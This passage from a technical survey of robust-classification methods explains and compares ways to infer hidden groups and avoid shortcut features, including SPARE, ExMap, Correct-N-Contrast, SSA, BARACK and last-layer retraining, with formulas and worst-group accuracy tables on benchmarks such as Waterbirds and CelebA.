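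The choice of features matters even more. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues replaced their network's features with those of BiT, an image model pretrained on a very large collection. Precision for blond men rose from 14% to 93%, recall fell from 88% to 68%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. But on the digits, clustering BiT features never isolated the 8s. BiT features also had lower silhouette scores on every dataset, so GEORGE's own selection rule would have excluded them even on CelebA, where they worked best.

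### Outputs from the first epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, avoid much of this irrelevant variation by clustering earlier. They prove for a simple network that a strong shortcut dominates the output at the start of training. Their method, SPARE, therefore trains for only one or two epochs on the standard benchmarks and runs k-means on the network's outputs within each class, with the number of clusters chosen by silhouette score. It then trains a model on examples drawn with probability

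$$p_i \propto \left(\frac{1}{|V_i|}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $|V_i|$ is the size of example $i$'s cluster. At $\lambda = 1$, all clusters in a class supply equally many examples. At $\lambda = 2$, a cluster one tenth the size of another supplies ten times as many examples as the larger one, and at $\lambda = 3$ a hundred times as many. Yang and colleagues use 1 when the silhouette score is at least 0.9 and otherwise 2 or 3. The higher values may help when a small cluster contains many majority examples, since equal sampling of the clusters would then leave the true groups unequal.

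SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above the group DRO baselines in the same comparison (89.9% and 88.9%). On Waterbirds, SPARE's clusters seem to matter more than its sampling. Training with group DRO on SPARE's clusters gave 87.6%, compared with 76.2% for GEORGE, and replacing group DRO with SPARE's sampling added four points.

This comparison favours SPARE, because Yang and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to choose the epoch for clustering. When Sohoni and colleagues used such labels to choose GEORGE's stopping point, it reached 83.8% on Waterbirds. SPARE normally clusters the model's outputs, but on CelebA Yang and colleagues clustered the last hidden layer because that worked better.

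A test on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes, is closer to the case where nobody knows the shortcut. Yang and colleagues inspected the clusters after two, four, six and eight epochs and noticed that many insects appeared on green leaves and that the network mistook many frogs for insects. They then checked the result by labelling the backgrounds by hand. SPARE's recall of minority examples was 92.8%, against 85.4% for GEORGE and 82.6% for JTT. Accuracy on the minority group of frogs rose from 80.8% with ERM to 92.3% with SPARE. All the reported frog accuracies are consistent with a group of 26 test images, so the improvement would be three frogs. The discovery of the link between insects and leaves is better evidence for SPARE than the gain in accuracy, though a person had to recognise what the clustered images had in common.

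### Explanation heatmaps

Features can also encode details that have no effect on the prediction. To exclude these, *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each prediction. It computes the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit, they receive 75% and 25% of its share.

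ExMap shrinks the heatmaps, clusters those of all classes together, and then divides each cluster by class. It does this for the validation images, then retrains the network's last layer on the same number of images from each resulting group. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran GEORGE's feature clustering with the same retraining step, which isolates the effect of the heatmaps on worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars contains pictures of urban and country cars, with either the background or a nearby object as the shortcut.

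| Benchmark | ERM | Clustered features | Clustered heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

Clustering heatmaps works better than clustering features in every comparison, but by no more than 2.3 points. On CelebA, feature clustering reaches 83.3% in these experiments, compared with 53.7% for the original GEORGE, so most of ExMap's lead over the original comes from other changes, such as the new second stage. The Waterbirds results provide little evidence about either kind of clustering, because the balanced validation set would help even with random clusters.

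Heatmaps have a larger advantage when both shortcuts in UrbanCars are present at once. When both the background and the object were unusual for the type of car, accuracy fell 69.0 points below average with ERM, 63.4 with clustered features and 30.7 with clustered heatmaps. Two shortcuts produce four groups per class, and clustering can in principle find all of them. An error set divides each class into only two parts. Heatmaps are less useful when the picture is crowded. Chakraborty and colleagues show failures on Waterbirds images in which people or other birds appear beside the bird to be classified.

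### A tree of easy and hard examples

After GEORGE, SPARE or ExMap has trained its final model, the clusters play no further part, and the model outputs only a class. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the groups into the classifier instead. They form the groups from correct and incorrect predictions and do no clustering:

1. Train a network with one output per class for one to three epochs.
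2. Divide each class into an easy node, for the examples the network classified correctly, and a hard node for the rest.
3. Give the network an output for each node and train it to predict an example's node.
4. Divide the nodes again in the same way if a further level helps, and merge hard nodes with fewer than 20 examples into their easy siblings.

The node with the highest output determines a new image's class and shows whether the image resembles the easy or hard examples of that class. To decide when to stop dividing, Garg and colleagues group the validation images by predicted second-level node and use the lowest accuracy among these groups, so they need no group labels.

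The hard nodes captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men. Garg and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy with earlier results, using a version of Colored MNIST with five classes:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 76.4% |
| ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% | – |
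| Tree | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 72.9% |

The tree does much better than GEORGE on Waterbirds and CelebA and somewhat worse on both digit datasets. On U-MNIST it does no better than ERM. Garg and colleagues explain that the network already classifies many of the 8s correctly in the first round, which sends them to the easy node. The stopping criterion is also less reliable on U-MNIST, where its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy during training is 0.43, compared with 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA.

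The same weakness appears on ISIC. The easy benign node captured 99.7% of the benign images with a patch, but the hard one captured only 47.3% of those without. GEORGE's clusters had separated the two groups almost completely, because they did not depend on the network making mistakes.

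## Contrastive pairing of examples that differ in the shortcut

Inferred groups can also determine which examples a network compares during training. Contrastive learning compares examples to train an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a feature vector. It moves the vector of one example, the *anchor*, towards the vectors of its *positives* and away from those of its *negatives*.

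*Correct-N-Contrast* (CnC; Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) chooses contrastive pairs so that the shortcut does not help distinguish positives from negatives. A useful positive has the same core feature as the anchor but a different shortcut value, and a useful negative has the same shortcut value but a different core feature. CnC uses the class label as a proxy for the core feature and the first-stage model's prediction as a proxy for the unknown shortcut value. Positives are therefore examples from the anchor's class for which the first-stage model predicts a different class than it does for the anchor, and negatives are examples from other classes for which it predicts the same class as for the anchor.

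Zhang and colleagues train the first-stage model with ERM, using a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping to keep it from memorizing the data. The model's predictions can be used directly, but they got better results by grouping its features into as many clusters as there are classes. They match clusters to classes so that as many examples as possible are labeled correctly, then use each example's cluster label as its prediction. They select the first-stage model with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so CnC still needs group labels for that set.

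### One anchor and its pairs

For an anchor with feature vector $z$, $M$ positives $z_m^+$ and $N$ negatives $z_n^-$, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z^\top z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(z^\top z_j^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z^\top z_n^-/\tau)}$$

All vectors have length 1, so $z^\top z_m^+$ is a similarity between −1 and 1. The temperature $\tau$, which is 0.1 on Waterbirds, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Training minimizes $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda = 0.75$.

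Suppose the anchor is a pelican on the ocean that the first-stage model predicts to be a waterbird. Its positive can be a gull in a forest, predicted to be a landbird, and its negative can be a sparrow on a lake, predicted to be a waterbird. With one positive and one negative, the loss simplifies to $\log(1 + e^{(s^- - s^+)/\tau})$, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are their similarities to the anchor. If the background dominates the features, $s^+$ might be 0.6 and $s^-$ 0.8, which gives a loss of 2.13 when $\tau = 0.1$. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

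Suppose the first-stage model misclassifies a blurred mallard on a lake as a landbird. CnC may then use the mallard as a positive, even though it has the same background as the pelican. Two extreme encoders show the effect, one that records only the background and one that records only the kind of bird. Each gives two images a similarity of 1 if they match in what it records and 0 if they don't.

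| Positive | Negative | Loss, background encoder | Loss, bird encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull in a forest | Sparrow on a lake | 10.0 | 0.00 |
| Mallard on a lake (wrong) | Sparrow on a lake | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gull in a forest | Sparrow in a forest (wrong) | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Mallard on a lake (wrong) | Sparrow in a forest (wrong) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One wrong choice removes most of the penalty for relying on the background but does not reward it. With two wrong choices, the background separates positives from negatives as well as the bird does. A mistake about the anchor alone has the same effect as two wrong choices. If the first-stage model correctly classifies a waterbird on land, that image's positives will mostly be on land too and its negatives on water. Such anchors are rare, since there are 19 times as many waterbirds on water as on land.

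### Changing the features or the weights

JTT and similar methods change how much each example counts in the average loss. Once the final model classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has little further influence, even if its features depend heavily on the background. The contrastive loss acts directly on the features and stays high as long as the pelican's vector is closer to the sparrow's than to the gull's.

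CnC also does some reweighting. A Waterbirds batch contains 68 images, 17 from each combination of true and predicted class, so the cross-entropy part of the objective trains on balanced inferred groups. Zhang and colleagues also tested predictive group invariance, which makes a model's predicted probabilities similar across inferred environments within a class. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.0% with ordinary batches and 79.5% with batches built as in CnC, the version used in their main comparison. Some of CnC's advantage over JTT may therefore come from its batches.

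### A bound on the gap between groups

Zhang and colleagues justify their focus on features with a theorem. They measure the *alignment loss* between two groups $G$ and $G'$ of the same class, which is the average distance between their members' feature vectors:

$$d(G, G') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x \in G}\sum_{x' \in G'} \big\| f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x') \big\|_2$$

Let $D_y$ be the largest such distance between groups in class $y$, $k_y$ the number of those groups, and $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

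$$L_{\text{worst}}(y) - L_{\text{average}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1 D_y + C_2 \max_g \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(k_y/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

The theorem assumes that the classifier on top of the encoder is linear, with a weight matrix that stretches vectors by a factor of at most $B$. It also assumes that the loss lies between 0 and $C_2$ and changes by at most $C_1$ times any change in the class scores, and that every group has at least one training example. The proof compares pairs of examples. If their feature vectors are a distance $d$ apart, their class scores differ by at most $Bd$ and their losses by at most $BC_1 d$. Averaging over all pairs bounds the difference between the two groups' training losses. The last term of the bound accounts for the difference between training loss and expected loss.

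That last term is large for small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land and $\delta = 0.05$, it is $0.73\,C_2$, so even if the two groups of waterbirds had identical features, the bound would allow a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. The inequality behind this term also assumes that the network was chosen independently of the examples, but the network was trained on them. Nor does a small distance show that a representation is useful, since a constant representation is useless and has a distance of zero. The theorem gives a reason to try alignment, but the evidence for CnC comes from experiments.

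### Accuracy and ablations

The worst-group accuracies below come from Zhang and colleagues. Their Colored MNIST has five classes and five colours, and the colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images.

| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | CnC | CnC, true shortcut labels | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.8% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
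| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% | – | 69.8% |

CnC's strongest result is on CelebA, where it beats JTT by 7.3 points and practically matches group DRO. On Waterbirds it beats the JTT result in the table by 4.7 points, but the one Liu and colleagues reported by only 1.8. On CivilComments CnC has no lead, and its average accuracy is 81.7%, compared with 91.1% for JTT. Using true shortcut labels adds only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, so better inference could hardly improve CnC on those datasets.

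Ablations of the sampling rule show how much the choice of pairs matters. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much information the features contain about the shortcut by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the shortcut from them. The distances and information estimates can be compared only within a dataset.

| How the pairs are chosen | Waterbirds: worst group / distance / shortcut information | CelebA: worst group / distance / shortcut information |
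|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3% / 6.93 / 4.84 | 61.5% / 3.83 / 3.22 |
| Negatives by different class only | 82.2% / 6.22 / 1.60 | 79.2% / 3.45 / 2.38 |
| Negatives by same prediction only | 86.1% / 6.67 / 0.16 | 75.0% / 3.37 / 2.13 |
| CnC | 88.5% / 6.02 / 0.02 | 88.8% / 3.00 / 1.45 |

Contrastive learning that ignores the first-stage predictions does no better than ERM on Waterbirds. CnC has the smallest distance on both datasets, as the theorem would suggest, but distance predicts accuracy poorly for the intermediate variants. On Waterbirds, choosing negatives by prediction alone gives a larger distance than choosing them by class alone, yet worst-group accuracy is about four points higher. The amount of information the representation contains about the background tracks accuracy more closely on that dataset.

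A further experiment minimized the distance directly instead of using the contrastive loss. On Waterbirds, the distance fell from 6.02 to 2.16, but worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.9%, and average accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 82.3%. On CelebA, both accuracies fell. CnC therefore does more than bring the groups of a class together, and pushing the negatives away seems to keep the classes apart.

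Two common practices in contrastive learning also reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Computing the loss on the output of extra layers after the encoder gave 82.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder can then retain shortcut information that the extra layers remove. Training the encoder first and the classifier afterwards gave 84.0%.

### With a weaker first-stage model

To test how much CnC depends on its first stage, Zhang and colleagues used the true colours in Colored MNIST as first-stage predictions and replaced a share of them at random. They gave JTT the same predictions.

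| Predictions replaced | JTT, worst group | CnC, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 25% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

Replacing 1% of the predictions is a harsh test because only 0.5% of the digits have a mismatched colour, so most of the apparent exceptions are then ordinary digits with a wrong prediction. CnC loses 4.1 points at this level and JTT loses 8.2. CnC stays ahead as the noise grows, but its accuracy falls by 27 points. A real first-stage model's mistakes are also not random, since it tends to classify the easier minority examples correctly.

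The actual first-stage models predicted the shortcut with 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. If those figures refer to the training images, the Waterbirds figure is uninformative, because the class label matches the background in 95.0% of them. The CelebA figure is more informative, since hair colour and gender match in only about 55% of the images.

CnC's advantage over JTT is less consistent when the encoder is frozen. Zhu and colleagues list results for both methods on frozen CLIP features. With the smaller CLIP model, CnC's worst-group accuracy is 61.2% on Waterbirds and 63.9% on CelebA, against 61.7% and 60.2% for JTT. With the larger model, CnC gets 84.5% and 79.2%, against 83.6% and 75.6% for JTT. The reason may be that contrastive training has too little to adjust when the encoder is frozen.

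### Pairs without a trained first-stage model

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) applies the idea to frozen models. It trains an *adapter*, a small network that transforms the frozen features. CLIP's own predictions from the class names replace the first-stage model. The adapter pulls together examples of one class that lie far apart and pushes apart nearby examples of different classes. Across nine benchmarks, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over CLIP's own predictions. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, contrastive adapters reached 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA with the smaller CLIP model, more than 20 points above CnC on both. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) also draws negatives from an example's nearest neighbours, or randomly from other classes, but adds the centre of the example's class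 to its positives.

A first-stage prediction can't show how strongly an example displays a shortcut, or whether it displays two, so *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the examples of each class by how early a network learns them. It removes an example from training once the network's probability for the correct class passes a threshold. If cows usually stand on grass in daylight and camels on sand at night, the network first learns the background. Once the examples it learned from the background are removed, the network has to use the lighting, and later the animal. *Sebra* also multiplies each example's gradient by a power of the probability of the correct class, the same factor as in Learning from Failure.

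Kappiyath and colleagues checked the ranking on UrbanCars against known shortcut labels, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking from ordinary training scored 0.12. Removing learned examples raised the score to 0.79, and the extra weights raised it to 0.85. The contrastive stage pairs each example with a positive of the same class but higher rank, which should display less of the shortcut. Negatives share its class and rank, so the contrastive loss separates examples that share a shortcut, and an added cross-entropy loss has to separate the classes. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 73.8%, compared with 33.3% for JTT and 75.7% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 72.3%, about three points above JTT. All the methods used a small group-labeled validation set for tuning.

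The most recent of these methods, from *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026), needs no predictions. It looks for pairs of examples from different classes that a frozen encoder places unusually close together. In UrbanCars, two images with the same class and background have an average similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584. Very similar images from different classes therefore probably share a shortcut. Of 16 million pairs from different classes, 18.1% share the background or the nearby object, but among the 986 pairs above the chosen similarity threshold, 94.8% do.

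Mertia and colleagues train a single matrix that transforms the frozen features. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after the transformation, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \max(0,\, s_{ij} - m_{\text{push}}) \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q} \max(0,\, m_{\text{pull}} - s_{ij})$$

The set $P$ contains the selected pairs from different classes, and $Q$ contains pairs from the same class that are far apart. Each pair stops affecting training once its similarity reaches the margin $m_{\text{push}}$ or $m_{\text{pull}}$. On the UrbanCars images where both shortcuts are misleading, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% with a linear classifier on the original features to 81.2%. In an ablation, the first term alone gave 48.4%, the second alone 6.5%, and the two together 83.9%.

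The gain is smaller on Waterbirds, from 73.7% to 80.0%. This is below the 84.5% that Zhu and colleagues list for CnC with their larger CLIP model, although the versions of CLIP differ. The method also depends on the shortcut strongly affecting the encoder's similarities, as a background does but a small copyright tag might not.

*SpurCon* (2026), a contrastive method for medical images, instead starts from a few images that experts chose for each value of a known shortcut. It averages the feature vectors for each value and uses these averages to infer the shortcut value of every other image.

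## Pseudo-labels from a few group labels or other outside information

A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model predicts and later training treats as if a person had assigned it. Error sets and clusters also supply pseudo-labels, but these may describe handwriting, lighting or class size instead of the shortcut. Labelling a few examples for the shortcut removes this uncertainty. For example, if someone has decided that the background matters and labelled it in a few images, an algorithm only has to recognise backgrounds in the rest.

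### Spread Spurious Attribute

JTT, CnC and many similar methods use a group-labelled validation set only to choose settings. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, asked how much more the same labels can achieve if an algorithm also trains on them. Their method, SSA, has four steps:

1. Divide the group-labelled examples into two halves, one to train a predictor of the shortcut and one to choose its settings.
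2. Divide the training set, which has no group labels, into three parts. For each part, train a predictor on the labelled half and the other two parts.
3. Let each predictor label the part it has not trained on.
4. Combine each predicted shortcut value with the known class to get a group, and run group DRO on these groups. Use the group-labelled examples for validation.

In step 2, a labelled example contributes the usual cross-entropy loss. An unlabelled example contributes only if the predictor is already confident about it, and the predictor's own best guess then serves as the label. If $\hat p(a \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of shortcut value $a$ and $\hat a(x)$ the most likely value, the loss on an unlabelled example is

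$$\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_a \hat p(a \mid x) \ge \tau_{(y,\, \hat a(x))}\Big\}\cdot \text{CE}\big(\hat p(\cdot \mid x),\, \hat a(x)\big)$$

where the first factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A predictor that trains on its own guesses reinforces them, right or wrong, which is why step 3 uses a predictor that has not seen the example.

The threshold $\tau$ differs between groups. With a single threshold, large groups dominate because the predictor reaches high confidence on them first. SSA fixes the threshold at 0.95 for the smallest group and sets the others so that no group supplies more examples than the smallest one. In a CelebA run with 5% of the validation labels, the predictor had 494 labelled training images, including only four of blond men. With a single threshold, blond men made up 0.68% of the examples used, less than their 0.83% share of the unlabelled data. Separate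 thresholds raised their share of the examples used to 29.5%, mostly by cutting the other three groups from more than 100,000 examples to about 1,700.

As a result, the predictor's recall on blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%, but its recall on blond women fell from 98.4% to 92.7%. Since there are about 17 blond women for every blond man, these rates imply that precision for blond men dropped from about 72% to 38%. The ablation measures only the predictor, so it doesn't show whether the final classifier improves.

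The final classifier does well in any case. Nam and colleagues reduced the number of labels step by step and compared worst-group accuracy with JTT's:

| Share of validation labels used | Waterbirds: JTT | Waterbirds: SSA | CelebA: JTT | CelebA: SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

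Group DRO with every training label reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA in the same experiments. On the two text datasets, cutting the labels to 5% lowered SSA's score by less than half a point.

The Waterbirds result depends on the balanced validation set. Five percent of that set includes about seven waterbirds on land, whereas a random sample of the same size with the training proportions would contain none about half the time. CelebA is better evidence, because blond men are as rare in its validation set as in training. On CelebA, 993 labelled images, including eight of blond men, were enough to come within two points of the result with full annotation.

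### BARACK and the cost of wrong groups

In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) independently developed a simpler version of the same idea. Their basic method trains the group predictor only on the examples with group labels and gives it the class label as an input. For a picture known to show a waterbird, the predictor only has to choose between "waterbird on land" and "waterbird on water". When they withheld the class label from the predictor, the final model's worst-group accuracy fell on all four of their datasets, often by ten points or more.

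With 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 for validation, BARACK reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on Waterbirds and 83.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.9% and 89.3% for group DRO with all labels. An annotator has to check more images than these counts suggest, because fewer than one CelebA image in a hundred shows a blond man. Finding 32 of them means checking about 3,750 images at random, or about 530 if the annotator looks only at images already labelled blond.

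Sohoni and colleagues also prove how mistakes of the group predictor affect the final model. Let $r$ be the predictor's highest error rate on any group, $q$ the share of the rarest group and $n$ the number of training examples. With high probability, the final model's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The division by $q$ reflects the problem of precision. If the predictor mislabels a share $r$ of a large group, up to about $rn$ wrong examples can end up in an inferred group that should have only $qn$ members. On CelebA, the predictor's highest error rate was 14.1% and $q$ is 0.85%, so $r/q$ is about 17, far too large for a useful guarantee.

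When the group predictor is learned from $m$ labelled examples, the bound becomes $1/(q\sqrt m)$, which is weaker than the $1/\sqrt{qm}$ bound for discarding the unlabelled data and training group DRO only on those examples. In the experiments, though, BARACK always beat this alternative.

Sohoni and colleagues suggest that BARACK does better than the bound because the predictor's mistakes are close to random. To test this, they added random mistakes to the true groups at the predictor's error rates. Group DRO on these corrupted groups did about as well as BARACK in most settings, and better on U-MNIST when labels were scarce. Error sets lack the advantage of near-random mistakes, whereas a predictor of backgrounds presumably errs when the background is unclear, which has little to do with how recognisable the bird is.

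Better use of the unlabelled data still helps when labels are very scarce. In U-CIFAR10, the task is to tell animals from vehicles, and 95% of the airplanes are missing from the training set. With eight labels per group, the predictor's worst-group accuracy was 42.9%, and also training it on its own confident predictions raised this to 83.7%. The final model improved much less, from 90.4% to 94.0%.

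### Known proportions without predicted groups

When the group is a person's religion or ethnicity, predicting it may be as objectionable as recording it without permission. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, therefore avoid estimating anyone's true group. They assume that the share $\bar p_j$ of each group $j$ is known, or that the labelled examples give a good estimate of it. Their method, Worst-off DRO, trains against the worst assignment of examples to groups that fits these shares:

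$$\min_\theta\; \max_{q}\; \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}}\; \sum_{j} q_j\, \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}}$$

Here $q_j$ is the weight of group $j$ (the weights sum to 1), and $\hat g_{ij}$ is the fraction of example $i$ assigned to group $j$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every assignment that agrees with the known labels and gives each group a share within $\epsilon$ of $\bar p_j$. If the true assignment belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, the objective is at least as high as the group DRO objective with the true groups, so a low value guarantees a low loss on every true group. Lokhande and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true assignment with high probability if labels are missing completely at random. That assumption may well not hold when, for example, people choose whether to disclose their religion.

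The worst assignment puts the examples with the highest losses into small groups. With no labelled examples and $\epsilon = 0$, the objective therefore matches that of CVaR DRO with $\alpha$ equal to the share of the smallest group. Known labels improve on this only a little. In the Waterbirds experiment, the smallest group has five labelled images and about 51 places that high-loss images can fill, whatever the reason for their high loss.

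Lokhande and colleagues labelled about a tenth of each training set. The table shows accuracy on the minority group:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, labelled tenth only | Worst-off DRO | Group DRO, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60% | 44% | 65% | 83% |
| Colored MNIST | 13% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Adult | 68% | 67% | 71% | 82% |
| CelebA | 45% | 40% | 49% | 80% |

Worst-off DRO always beats the two methods that ignore part of the data, but it closes less than a quarter of the gap between ERM and group DRO with all group labels, except on Colored MNIST. BARACK and SSA close most of that gap in their own experiments. Not predicting groups protects privacy but greatly reduces accuracy.

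### Spending the labels on the last layer

Pezeshki and colleagues raise *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) as an alternative to inferring groups. DFR, from *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), freezes all but the last layer of an ordinary network and retrains that layer on a small set in which every group is equally common.

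This works only if the frozen layers represent the core feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested the networks on the usual images and on birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey background |
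|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could still recognise birds almost as well as one trained on images with no backgrounds. It had learned the core feature but gave the background too much weight. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, which may account for some of this.

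A harder test used no pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as an easy shortcut, and the bottom half showed a second picture, which served as the core feature. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier on the network's features recovered the core feature nearly as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, the linear classifier still worked well if the second picture was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

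Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, compare the two uses of labels most directly. Their method, CROIS, retrains the last layer with group DRO on half of the group-labelled validation set and uses the other half to choose the final model. They set its worst-group accuracy beside SSA's:

| Labels used | Waterbirds: SSA / CROIS | CelebA: SSA / CROIS |
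|---|---|---|
| 100% of validation set | 89.0% / 90.9% | 89.8% / 88.5% |
| 20% | 88.9% / 90.4% | 88.9% / 89.6% |
| 10% | 88.9% / 88.2% | 90.0% / 87.6% |
| 5% | 87.1% / 87.8% | 86.7% / 87.3% |

With all validation labels, CROIS also leads by 0.8 points on MultiNLI and 0.4 on CivilComments. Which method leads varies with no clear pattern, and most differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) lists similarly mixed results for DFR, which is 3.9 points ahead of SSA on Waterbirds and 1.5 behind on CelebA.

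Retraining the last layer is therefore the better default, because it reaches the same accuracy with much less computation. On Waterbirds, SSA's three predictors took about nine hours to train, followed by 2.3 hours of group DRO, whereas retraining the last layer only requires fitting a linear classifier. Few labels suffice because the last layer has few parameters. When Nguyen and colleagues ran group DRO on the same 30% of the CelebA training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% for the last layer alone and 78.3% for the whole network. The labelled examples must be ones the network has not been trained on, though. On CelebA, retraining on images that the network had already fitted gave a worst-group accuracy of only 69.2%.

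Inferring groups has an advantage when the frozen features are poor, because SSA can train a whole network on thousands of pseudo-labelled images. It also assigns a group to every training example, which a person can inspect and other methods can use. For example, CnC lost 0.8 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and none on CelebA when it used SSA's groups instead of the true ones.

### Describing the shortcut with other images

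Someone who knows the shortcut can also describe it without labelling any of the training data. In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (not the SPARE team) do this with small sets of pictures. For Waterbirds, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 50 pictures of land and 50 of water, with prompts that didn't ask for birds.

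Concept DRO trains a network with ERM and fits a linear classifier that separates the network's features for the two sets of pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary runs from "water" to "land". Concept DRO measures the cosine similarity between this direction and the features of every training and validation image, then fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores. It treats images that belong to the curve with the higher average score as having a land background. It then runs group DRO on the inferred groups and also uses them to choose settings, so it requires no group labels.

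The inferred groups had an average precision of 76.3% and an average recall of 83.9% on Waterbirds, and 78.0% and 78.5% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, close to the results of SSA with the full validation set. With fewer pictures, 40 in total, Concept DRO was still competitive with CnC.

The content of the pictures matters much more than their number. Yang and colleagues got the best results with prompts for bamboo, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes, which they used because they knew that the dataset's backgrounds came from those categories. Prompts for the habitats of landbirds and waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 80.1%. Prompts for just a land or water background lowered it to 53.1%, below the 62.6% listed for ERM. On CelebA, the most general prompts lowered worst-group accuracy by about 12 points.

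A language model could suggest shortcuts and write the prompts, which would help when nobody has thought of the right shortcut. But plausible prompts can still produce the wrong groups, as the land and water prompts show. Concept DRO's validation might not reveal the error, because it measures worst-group accuracy on those same inferred groups. Someone would have to label at least a few images to check them.

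### A second dataset

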